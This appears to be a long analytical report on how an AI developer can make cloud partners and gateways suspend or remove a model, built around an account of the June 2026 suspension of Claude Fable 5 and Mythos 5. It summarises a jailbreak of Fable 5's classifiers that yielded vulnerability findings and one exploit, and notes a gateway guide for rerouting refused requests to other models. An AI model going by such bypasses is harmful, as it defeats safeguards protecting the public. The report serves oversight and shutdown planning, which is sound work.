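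Batch jobs are harder to stop because the customer submits a file of prompts and Bedrock processes them later, when it has capacity, saving the results to storage for the customer to collect. If Bedrock checks permission only when it accepts the file, a job submitted before the stop could continue afterwards. If it checks permission for every prompt, the job fails at the next one. AWS's public documents don't make clear which it does, so a developer should explicitly ask AWS to cancel the queue.

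Customers can also build a profile identifier into an agent, a document search system, or a "flow" (a fixed sequence of steps that includes calls to a model). These programs may call the model at any hour with no one present. Stored identifiers do little harm while the model is off, but the programs would start using it again as soon as service resumed, even if their owners had not reviewed what went wrong.

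Some customers pay for reserved capacity, machines set aside for their use. AWS sold Fable 5 only by the token at its launch, so it had no such reservations to end in June. When AWS announces the retirement of a model that does have reservations, they continue until the final date. Databricks, whose data platform is available on Microsoft's cloud, has a stricter final step. Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy* explains that every Databricks endpoint using a retired model goes into a failed state, and that customers can delete the endpoint but not restart it. An emergency stop must also prevent restarts, or a customer could undo it from a control panel.

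Blocking a model by name might miss its fine-tuned versions, which customers make by training the model further on their own data and which have their own names. AWS restricts these versions when it begins to retire the original model, which implies that it records which model each version came from. But AWS's *Model lifecycle* still allows customers to keep using existing versions during the notice period, and even to set up new deployments of versions they had trained before it began. A developer that had found a dangerous fault in the original weights would want all of these stopped too, since further training may not have removed the fault.

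### Unloading and deleting the weights

For a suspension, AWS can stop here. For a removal, it must also unload the weights from its servers and delete every stored copy. It needs to do both. A server that has already loaded a model can usually keep running it after someone deletes the file. Cloud software also often restarts failed servers automatically, and a restarted server would reload the weights if the file and the instruction to load it were still there. AWS would therefore do best to refuse requests first, then cancel the instruction to load the model, unload the weights and delete the files. Deletion should come last because it is the hardest step to undo if the removal request turns out to be a mistake.

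A retirement notice does not prove that a partner has deleted anything. AWS tells customers that a model is "removed from all AWS Regions" after its end date, but makes an exception for customers who have privately arranged continued access with the developer. AWS could not serve those customers without the weights, so "removed" must sometimes mean only that the model is no longer on general sale.

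After the June suspension, Zheng (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model had returned to a gateway run by the software company Vercel, and described it as the same model with updated safety classifiers. This also does not show whether AWS kept its copies throughout or Anthropic delivered them again. Keeping them would have been much simpler and seems more likely.

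### Why clouds make global changes in stages

Cloud companies can spread a small change worldwide in seconds, but they usually avoid this because a mistake would spread just as fast. Google Cloud made such a mistake on 12 June 2025, exactly a year before the Claude suspension. Google's full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives unusually precise times for the spread of a change and for an emergency switch-off.

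The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether a request to a Google service has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check. It installed the code region by region, as it normally does, but this didn't reveal the fault because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. Google had not put the check behind a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn a feature on for a few projects first.

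At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a person or program at Google entered a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control crashed when it tried to read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again. Many Google services, including the Vertex Gemini API, which customers used to access Google's own models, then rejected outside requests.

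Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had a "red button", a switch prepared in advance to turn off this part of the software. It was ready to use about 25 minutes after the start, and Google finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. But in "us-central1", Google's large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

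| Event | Time from the start |
|---|---|
| Faulty policy reaches all regions | Seconds |
| Engineers begin work | Within 2 minutes |
| Engineers find the cause | Within 10 minutes |
| Red button ready | About 25 minutes |
| Red button applied everywhere | Within 40 minutes |
| Last region recovers | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |

These figures are only a rough guide to how long stopping a model would take, because Google was switching off a quota check and first had to diagnose a fault, which a partner responding to a stop request would not need to do. Data can reach every region in seconds, but the emergency procedure carried out by people took most of an hour, even though Google already had a switch and very experienced staff.

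Google (2025) also reported, in a shorter notice, that the outage did not affect "existing streaming and IaaS resources". IaaS resources are machines that customers rent. It is unclear from the notice whether "streaming" included answers from AI models, but the notice supports the general point that work already running in a service can continue after new requests are blocked.

Google promised changes that make another outage less likely but could hamper an emergency stop. It planned to copy global data to its regions in steps, with time between them to detect errors. A stop that used the same route, for example by setting a model's quota to zero, would spread more slowly unless Google kept a faster route for emergencies. Google also planned to make Service Control "fail open", meaning requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for a quota check, but if the same check enforced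 a suspension, a crash could turn the model back on.

A partner can get most of the benefit of a staged rollout without the delay by testing before an emergency. It could install a block that only refuses requests for one named model, test it region by region on an unimportant model, and keep it ready. In an emergency, staff would enter only the model's name. They would still need a safeguard against a wrong or blank name, because a block that matched every model would cut off every AI customer on the cloud.

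### How long the whole stop takes

For each partner, the time to stop has four parts. Notification lasts from the moment the developer sends the request until the right person reads it. The decision includes authentication and approval. Propagation is the time the block needs to reach every region, and draining is the time until the last running work ends. If the developer contacts all partners at once, the model has stopped everywhere after

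**T = max over all partners of (notification + decision + propagation + draining).**

The formula takes the largest of the partners' totals, so the slowest partner alone determines T. In the invented example below, four partners take between 10 and 245 minutes.

| Partner | Notification | Decision | Propagation | Draining | Total in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
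| C | 15 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| D | 180 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 245 |

The stop is complete after 245 minutes, or just over four hours. The average of 95 minutes is irrelevant to a developer that has to stop the model everywhere. Faster procedures at A, B or C would not change the total time.

D spends three hours on notification, perhaps because the request went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. If the developer could call a number at D that someone always answered, and this cut notification to 15 minutes, D would finish after 80 minutes. C would then be the slowest, so the whole stop would take 90 minutes, and shortening it further would require speeding up C.

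If all four partners had instead agreed in advance to act on an authenticated signal without human approval, notification and decision would take almost no time. Only propagation and draining would remain, which take 5 minutes at A, 15 at B and 35 each at C and D, so the stop would be complete after 35 minutes. In this example, most of the delay comes from people, and faster servers would help little. The real split between human and technical delay is unknown because no partner has published one. But anyone who stole the means to send the automatic signal could shut the model down worldwide.

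A developer may care more about the chance of meeting a deadline than about how long any one shutdown takes. If each of the four partners again has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping the model in time, the chance that all four do is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 per cent. For the combined chance to reach 95 per cent, each partner would need a chance of about 98.7 per cent, which means missing the deadline only about a quarter as often.

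Delays at real partners are unlikely to be independent. A developer's mistake, such as an outdated contact list or an unclear request, would delay all of them, and so would a US public holiday. Cloud companies also share infrastructure. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) notes that the failure at Google affected some services of Cloudflare, a separate internet company. During such an outage, more than one partner might be unable to act on a developer's request. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page depended on the systems that had failed.

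When delays can share a cause, a developer that assumes they are independent will underestimate the chance that all its partners are on time, and greatly underestimate the chance that all are late. Suppose each of four partners is late in 5 per cent of emergencies, including 3 per cent in which a common problem delays all four, and that separate problems cause the other delays. The chance that all four are on time is then about 89 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if all delays were independent, because the delays coincide more often and so affect fewer emergencies. The chance that all four are late is about 3 in 100, compared with 1 in 160,000.

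Partners would have to rehearse a shutdown to measure how likely they are to meet a deadline. Neither they nor the developers have published results of any rehearsal.

### Resellers and gateways

Resellers hold no weights, so a developer doesn't need their cooperation to stop a model. Once every supplier behind a reseller stops serving the model, the reseller can no longer sell it.

A reseller with only one supplier loses a model as soon as that supplier pauses it. APIYI (2026), a reseller that got Claude Fable 5 from AWS, announced in June that it was pausing the model because AWS had done so, and that it would resume when AWS did. Customers who tried to use Fable 5 during the pause received an error message from AWS Bedrock. The older Claude models stayed on sale.

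A gateway with several suppliers may keep serving a model after one of them stops. A gateway is a reseller that gives programmers one address for many models and chooses where to send each request. If one supplier returns an error, the gateway can try another supplier of the same model, which undermines a stop. Vercel's gateway can also switch to a different model, which doesn't undermine a stop. Zheng showed customers how to have a request go to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 when Anthropic's safeguards refused it on Fable 5.

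Suppose a gateway handles 1,000 requests a minute for the model, split among the four invented partners. It normally sends 400 to A, 300 to B, 200 to C and 100 to D. When a partner stops serving the model, the gateway divides that partner's share among the others in proportion to their normal traffic.

| Minutes after the stop request | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
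| 10 to 35 | 0 | 500 | 333 | 167 |
| 35 to 90 | 0 | 0 | 667 | 333 |
| 90 to 245 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| After 245 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For simplicity, the table assumes that each partner accepts requests until its total time is up. Under this assumption, the gateway's customers notice nothing for four hours. A's staff would see their traffic fall to zero after ten minutes and might reasonably report success, although total use of the model had not fallen.

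After the developer asks them to stop, the partners answer 245,000 of the gateway's requests with rerouting, compared with 57,000 without it. The shutdown takes 245 minutes either way because D takes that long to stop, but with rerouting, the earlier stops by A, B and C don't reduce the number of requests answered.

In practice, D might not accept ten times its normal traffic from one customer. If its quota for the gateway were 300 requests a minute and C could take the rest until it stopped, the total would be 136,500 requests, still more than twice the figure without rerouting. A quota closer to the gateway's normal use would reduce the total further, even before anyone at D had read the developer's message. However, customers want spare capacity for busy periods, and gateways exist partly to provide it.

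The gateway could solve the problem itself by rejecting requests that name the model as soon as it learned of the stop, so a developer should notify the large gateways at the same time as its partners. The developer may not know all of them, because a gateway can buy from a partner without a contract with the developer. Companies that have written their own software to switch between clouds are even harder to find.

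Clearer error messages would reach gateways that the developer doesn't know. Slides by the programmer quiver (2025) show that a customer who asks Bedrock for a retired model can get the error "This model version has reached the end of its life." The error that APIYI passed on in June began with a statement that the software had "exceeded maximum number of attempts", which looks like a temporary fault and could lead a gateway to try elsewhere. If partners agreed on a code meaning that the developer had suspended a model everywhere, a gateway could recognise it and stop rerouting. An operator determined to keep selling could ignore the code, but most rerouting is automatic and isn't meant to defeat a suspension.

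Gateways also rely on services that collect outage notices from many clouds. IsDown, one of these services, listed the June withdrawal as a "minor" outage in Northern Virginia, even though the notice itself applied to all regions. A program that read only the label would have treated the withdrawal as a local fault and looked for another supplier.

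## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to stop offering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its own services and on three partners' clouds because of a US government order. As far as is known, all three partners complied. A precise switch-off time is public only for Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which still served at least one customer more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. For the partners' clouds, there are only notices and later remarks, some of them undated.

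### The warning and the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like their successors, they share one set of weights and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of the partners, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior government officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. An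 unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon does not discuss such contacts.

Several calls followed between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then sent a letter, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

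The government had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address reveals at best where a customer is, and a business account reveals little about which employee is using it. Selling through partners made checking harder. Anthropic can't see who uses Claude on Bedrock, so Amazon would have had to check those users, and a gateway would have had to check its own customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls for users' nationality.

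### The evening of 12 June

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a status notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:01 p.m. | The programmer Simon Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 p.m. (probably) | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 p.m. | Last successful request in Willison's test |
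| 9:59 p.m. | First refused request in Willison's test |
| 10:03 p.m. | Anthropic reports errors on Opus 4.8 |

The times of the two notices come from IsDown, which collects outage notices. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's notice at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, without a time zone. IsDown's separate list of Claude incidents (2026) gives the time as 00:50 UTC, which is 8:50 p.m. Eastern. IsDown lists Amazon's notice at 1:26 a.m., also without a time zone. That time is very probably UTC too, which would put Amazon's notice four hours and five minutes after the order. Another aggregator's page, Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the same time for Anthropic's notice, but this adds little evidence because both services presumably copied Anthropic's status page.

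Willison's test is much better evidence because it shows when the model stopped answering. At 9:01 p.m., Willison (2026) noted on his blog that he still had access to Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat app and coding tool. He then ran a script that sent "hi" to the API about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded at 9:57 p.m., and the 37th failed at 9:59 p.m. with an error message that Fable 5 was not available and a recommendation to use Opus 4.8.

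Anthropic announced the suspension 69 minutes before Willison lost access to the models. It may have blocked accounts in groups, or posted the notice when it ordered the suspension rather than when the order took effect. Willison tested only one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Even Anthropic's notice about its own servers was early for at least one customer, so a developer can't treat the time of a partner's notice as the time of the switch-off.

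Anthropic posted its notice 209 minutes after the order, and Willison's first refusal came 69 minutes later, 278 minutes after the order. Anthropic hasn't published an account of how it spent the first 209 minutes. It presumably had to take legal advice, decide whether it could keep serving Americans, write a public statement and contact its partners. People therefore probably caused most of the delay, as in the invented example of four partners, but 69 minutes is also a long time for a company to take to switch off a model on servers it runs itself.

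Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. If that period began with the letter, it ended at 6:51 p.m., and the API kept responding to Willison's requests for three more hours. But the period may have begun with an earlier call. No official seems to have publicly complained that Anthropic took too long.

Four minutes after Willison first had a request refused, Anthropic reported "elevated errors" on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's users may have overloaded Opus 4.8, the recommended replacement, by switching to it all at once. The timing could also be a coincidence, because Opus 4.8 had errors on 8 June, before Fable 5 was released. A developer planning an emergency stop should still keep spare capacity for the model it sends customers to.

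### The partners' clouds

Amazon's is the only hyperscaler notice with a known time. AWS said in it that Anthropic made its request "to support compliance" with the government's directive. The government had sent the order to Anthropic, so the request came to AWS from the developer, as it would have to if a developer were acting on its own.

AWS posted its notice 33 minutes before Willison's access ended. If AWS acted quickly, access through Bedrock may have ended before access through Anthropic's own API. Nobody seems to have published a test like Willison's for Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, so the order is unknown.

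The evidence that Fable 5 was suspended on Google Cloud is indirect. Google Cloud listed the model's arrival in its release notes on 9 June but added no entry in June or July for its suspension or return. The model must have been off, however, because on 30 June Anthropic promised to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible".

That promise is also the main evidence for Foundry. Microsoft's 9 June announcement of Fable 5 on Foundry has no note about the suspension. On 29 June, Microsoft made Claude generally available there, and Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasted this launch with the dispute over the two missing models. Microsoft's cooperation may hardly have mattered, because Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry and could refuse the requests itself. The suspension tested partners'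 willingness to act mainly on Bedrock and Google's own Claude service.

| Channel | Best evidence that it stopped | Time of the switch-off | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Willison's test | 9:59 p.m. on 12 June, for one account | 1 July |
| Anthropic's apps | Anthropic's statement and status notice | After 9:01 p.m. on 12 June, for one account | 1 July |
| Claude Platform on AWS | One secondary report | Unknown | Date unknown |
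| Amazon Bedrock | AWS's notice | Unknown | At least partly on 1 July |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic's later promise to restore it | Unknown | Date unknown |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's later promise to restore it | Unknown | Date unknown |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub's note of 12 June | 12 June, hour unknown | Date unknown |
| Vercel's gateway | Vercel's undated notice | Unknown | 1 July |

The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), the secondary report on the Claude Platform on AWS, states that Bedrock, Foundry, Copilot and others "all lost it at once". No published shutdown times support this. The article also describes new requests that "quietly fell back" when the model disappeared. This may have happened in some products, but Willison's script received an error.

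### Copilot and the gateways

GitHub (2026) added an editor's note dated 12 June to its launch announcement, saying it had suspended Fable 5 that day "across all GitHub Copilot experiences". At launch it had listed ten of these, including the website, a phone app and plug-ins for several code editors. GitHub gave Anthropic's announcement as its reason. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

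Other companies seem to have reacted only after requests began to fail. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant. According to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026), everyone who selected the model got an error, which caused high error rates in two of GitLab's services. GitLab then removed Fable 5 from its software, and users had to choose another model manually.

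Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own AI gateway, posted a notice about failing requests at 4:25 a.m. Eastern on 13 June, more than six hours after Willison's first refused request. The copy of the notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, when Fable 5 was still off everywhere. A developer that used such notices to check whether a model was off might have wrongly concluded that one gateway had restored it after two days.

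LLM Gateway reported in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* that it had closed both its Anthropic and Bedrock routes and that its routing now skipped the model. These changes would prevent it from sending requests refused by one supplier to another. However, the notice is undated and gives a "usage-policy matter with Anthropic" as the reason, so it may concern a different event.

Automated tests would have timed the suspension much more precisely than these notices. The monitor described in thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status* sent requests to Anthropic's API and to the gateway OpenRouter every five minutes, and showed Fable 5 still suspended later in June. If Anthropic had run the same test from an ordinary customer account on each partner's cloud, it would have known to within about five minutes when each tested route closed. It may have done so without publishing the results.

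### The argument over the bypass

Anthropic accepted that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard, but denied that this justified a recall. Its main distinction was between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. In its first statement, Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it, which security staff do every day.

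Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests along with harmful ones, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would unlock only requests in this harmless "safety margin". Anthropic considered that Amazon's finding fell within the margin.

Anthropic's best evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit; it named eight, including Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker without Fable 5 could still use other models to get everything that Amazon's researchers had got from it. Anthropic also warned that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to every developer.

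According to Nolan's summary, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei had refused and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Anthropic's side complained that nobody had told it of a national security threat beforehand, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of one.

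An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not refute this. Those models could match what one method had extracted from Fable 5, but the official seems to have been worried about what a better method might extract from the same weights. Anthropic could answer that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but it had also written that somebody would probably find one eventually. The two sides disagreed about whether one narrow bypass, three days after launch, was a sign that a broad one was close.

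Semafor reported a more urgent reason, which was that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Most of the public detail about Amazon's finding comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and its account changed a little. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code in one case. Willison copied the first statement that night, and in his copy Anthropic refers to reviewing "the report". In the later text, this is "a report that we believe is the basis" of the order. Anthropic was evidently arguing from incomplete information on the first evening. Its later claims are more specific, and it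 made them after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government doesn't seem to have published its own technical case.

### The return

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic restored their access before it brought back Fable 5. Anthropic already knew who these customers were, so it could reopen Mythos 5 to some and keep it closed to others. It had been unable to do this with the members of the public who used Fable 5.

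The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide on 1 July, after almost 19 days off, and Zheng announced the model's return to Vercel's gateway the same day.

Access to Fable 5 on Bedrock returned at least partly on 1 July. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tested it at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time that day and got an answer using the US identifier. The global identifier failed, returning an internal error from Northern Virginia and a data-settings error from Tokyo. The newer "Mantle" address returned a message in all five regions that the model did not exist. The data-settings error may have been specific to the tester's account, and the tester had not tried Mantle before the suspension, so Fable 5 may never have worked there. Still, the result suggests that Bedrock's routes can reopen at different times, and they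 may also close at different times.

*Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), a weekly summary by the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, described AWS as still working to get Fable 5 back onto Bedrock that week. Classmethod's successful request shows that at least one route was open early on 1 July. Both accounts can be true if AWS was still restoring other routes.

The same test showed Fable 5 as active in five regions, up from two on 10 June. Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo were new, and Stockholm was no longer listed. If AWS keeps a copy of the weights in every region it lists as active, it made at least four new copies between 10 June and 1 July, possibly during the suspension. However, the list may only show where AWS lets customers call the model. Either way, a partner can still copy the weights while refusing customers' requests, so a developer worried about theft would need to forbid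 copying separately.

Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier. Anthropic said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming. Someone had to install the classifier on each cloud before reopening the model there. Bedrock was answering requests within a day of the government's decision, so Anthropic had probably sent it to AWS in advance. Classmethod did not test whether the classifier was running.

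Anthropic then began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposal, companies would score each finding on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should shorten Anthropic's response time, but the proposal sets no deadline for a partner to switch off a model.

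### Why the partners had little reason to refuse

The partners' compliance is weaker evidence of Anthropic's own power to stop sales than it seems, because the government had ordered the restriction. A partner that kept selling the models to foreigners would have risked a conflict with the Commerce Department as well as with Anthropic. The order was also public within hours, so Amazon and Google didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

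Amazon had even less reason to resist the suspension, although it profited from the model. Its own researchers had found the problem, and its chief executive had reportedly taken it to the government. Having helped to cause the suspension, Amazon could hardly argue that the model should stay on sale.

The suspension also cost the partners little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. GitHub was still rolling it out and had left it off by default for companies. Customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, so the partners kept most of their Claude revenue. Suspending a model that customers had used in their products for months would have cost the partners far more and given their lawyers a reason to look for objections.

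The suspension did not require anyone to prove that the weights had been deleted. Anthropic, AWS, GitHub and Vercel all wrote of disabling, suspending or revoking access, and none mentioned unloading or deleting anything. By Anthropic's account, the order concerned access by foreign nationals, so a suspension was enough. The suspension therefore did not test whether a partner would delete its copies on request, or how the developer could check.

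A developer might have to ask cloud providers to stop a model without government backing, for instance because its staff had seen agents behave dangerously in a test and could not yet explain why. Amazon or Google would then have only the developer's word that the stop was needed, and complying would disappoint many paying customers. Their contracts with the developer would determine whether they had to act.

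## What the contracts let a developer demand

A partner offers a developer's model under a distribution agreement, which sets out what each company must supply and how they share the money. The agreement could give the developer a right to demand that the partner stop offering the model. That right is weak without a deadline, because a partner could promise to comply next week without having refused. The agreement could, for instance, require the partner to refuse new requests within an hour of the demand. It also needs a remedy, meaning an action the developer can take or money it can collect if the partner misses the deadline.

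The companies have published very little of these agreements. Most of what is known comes from competition authorities, which read the contracts and released parts of them, and from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The June suspension is weak evidence of what a developer can demand, because AWS wrote that Anthropic had "asked" it to revoke access, which could mean a contractual demand or a favour.

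### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). To protect trade secrets, they usually left out which company had agreed to which terms. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, before Microsoft sold Claude or Amazon sold GPT.

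The staff found that the cloud companies held shares or profit rights in the developers and took part of their revenue, in some cases including revenue from the developer's own API. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Some cloud companies had exclusive or preferential treatment, and several could test or commercialise the developer's technology. The staff's chapter on key terms describes no right for a developer to have a model taken down. This is only weak evidence that no such right existed, because the staff were studying competition and blacked out many passages.

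Some of the terms could still affect a stop. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Withdrawing a flagship model would surely count as one, so the developer might have to give notice first unless the contract makes an exception for emergencies.

Several cloud companies also had parity rights, which entitled them to be treated as well as other sellers. One said its main request was to get models and updates as soon as they came out elsewhere. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not launch a model on its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers.

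The companies evidently wrote these clauses for launches, but a partner could also invoke them against a withdrawal. If Anthropic withdrew a model from one cloud but kept selling it on others, that cloud could complain of unequal treatment. Withdrawing the model from every cloud at once would be easier to defend because it treats all the sellers alike. The clauses would be most awkward for a developer that distrusted only one partner, perhaps because thieves had got close to that partner's copy of the weights.

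The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined two of the same partnerships and named the companies. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic had made a long-term commitment to give AWS customers access to future generations of its models on Bedrock. This commitment binds Anthropic, which might breach it by withdrawing a model unless the contract makes an exception for emergencies. A competent lawyer would have asked for such an exception, but readers can't tell whether there is one because the CMA, at the companies' request, deleted the text that follows the commitment.

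Anthropic had also licensed its models to Amazon for use in Amazon's own services. Amazon told the CMA that its engineers would access the models through Bedrock, so a block there should stop these uses too, as long as AWS applies it to Amazon's internal accounts as well as to paying customers. A contract should state that a block covers internal accounts, because otherwise a partner could close the model to the public and keep using it in its own products.

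Amazon could consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise concerns about them. This is well short of a veto, but a partner that disliked a demand might insist on being consulted before acting on it. Amazon also had a right to early notice of any change of control at Anthropic and a set period to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. No comparable procedure with a time limit is known for an emergency stop.

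Google's distribution terms are in a Strategic Alliance Agreement signed in March 2024. The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that the agreements did not let Google steer Anthropic's commercial policy, for example by making a decision depend on Google's consent. Anthropic could therefore probably decide to withdraw a model without Google's permission, but that doesn't mean Google had to switch the model off by a certain hour, or at all.

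Both authorities wanted to know how much power the cloud companies had over the developers. An emergency stop depends on how much power the developers have over the cloud companies, which neither authority had reason to investigate. Their investigations also predate Anthropic's cloud deal with Microsoft, signed in November 2025, and its new one with Amazon, signed in April 2026.

### Anthropic's prospectus

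Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the prospectus US law requires before a public share sale. A company must normally attach the contracts on which its business substantially depends, although it may black out sensitive terms. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) highlights terms about funding, shares and votes. The filing does not seem to have revealed any clause on stopping a model.

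One of the funding terms could make Anthropic slower to ask for a stop. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A suspension of a few days would hardly affect a yearly target, but a long one might. Anthropic would then have to weigh an uncertain danger against money it needs for chips.

The filing does show how much Anthropic depends on its partners. The three clouds brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The partners bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes an earlier,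 confidential draft in which Anthropic acknowledged that these ties could lead to conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing capacity.

Anthropic also told investors that its customer identity checks vary by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Anthropic doesn't know a customer's name, it can't ask a partner to close that customer's account.

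OpenAI has no comparable public filing. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late October, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI's share sale in 2027. Outsiders can learn about the contracts under which Microsoft and Amazon sell GPT only from the FTC's anonymised findings and the companies' own announcements.

### What the partner owes its own customers

Partners have considerable freedom to stop a service suddenly under their standard customer contracts. This matters because a partner that owed customers compensation for a sudden stop would hesitate to cut them off. Under its customer agreement in 2025, AWS had to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function of a service, unless waiting would create a security problem or break the law. AWS could suspend a customer immediately if that customer's use posed a security risk. It could also end the agreement immediately if its relationship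 with an outside technology supplier ended, or if the supplier required a change in how AWS provided the technology.

Google's general cloud terms were similar that year. Google promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, and the terms allowed immediate suspension where the law required it or where a customer's use could harm the service or other customers.

A partner's customers may also have to accept terms for the model itself. For example, AWS's model card for Fable 5 links to an end-user licence. Anthropic is the seller in Foundry, so a customer there would have to complain to Anthropic if the model were stopped.

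Anthropic's own commercial terms in 2025 let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believed that its services were at risk or under attack, if the customer had broken certain rules, or if the law prohibited the service. Anthropic promised to make reasonable efforts to give notice and accepted no liability for the customer's losses.

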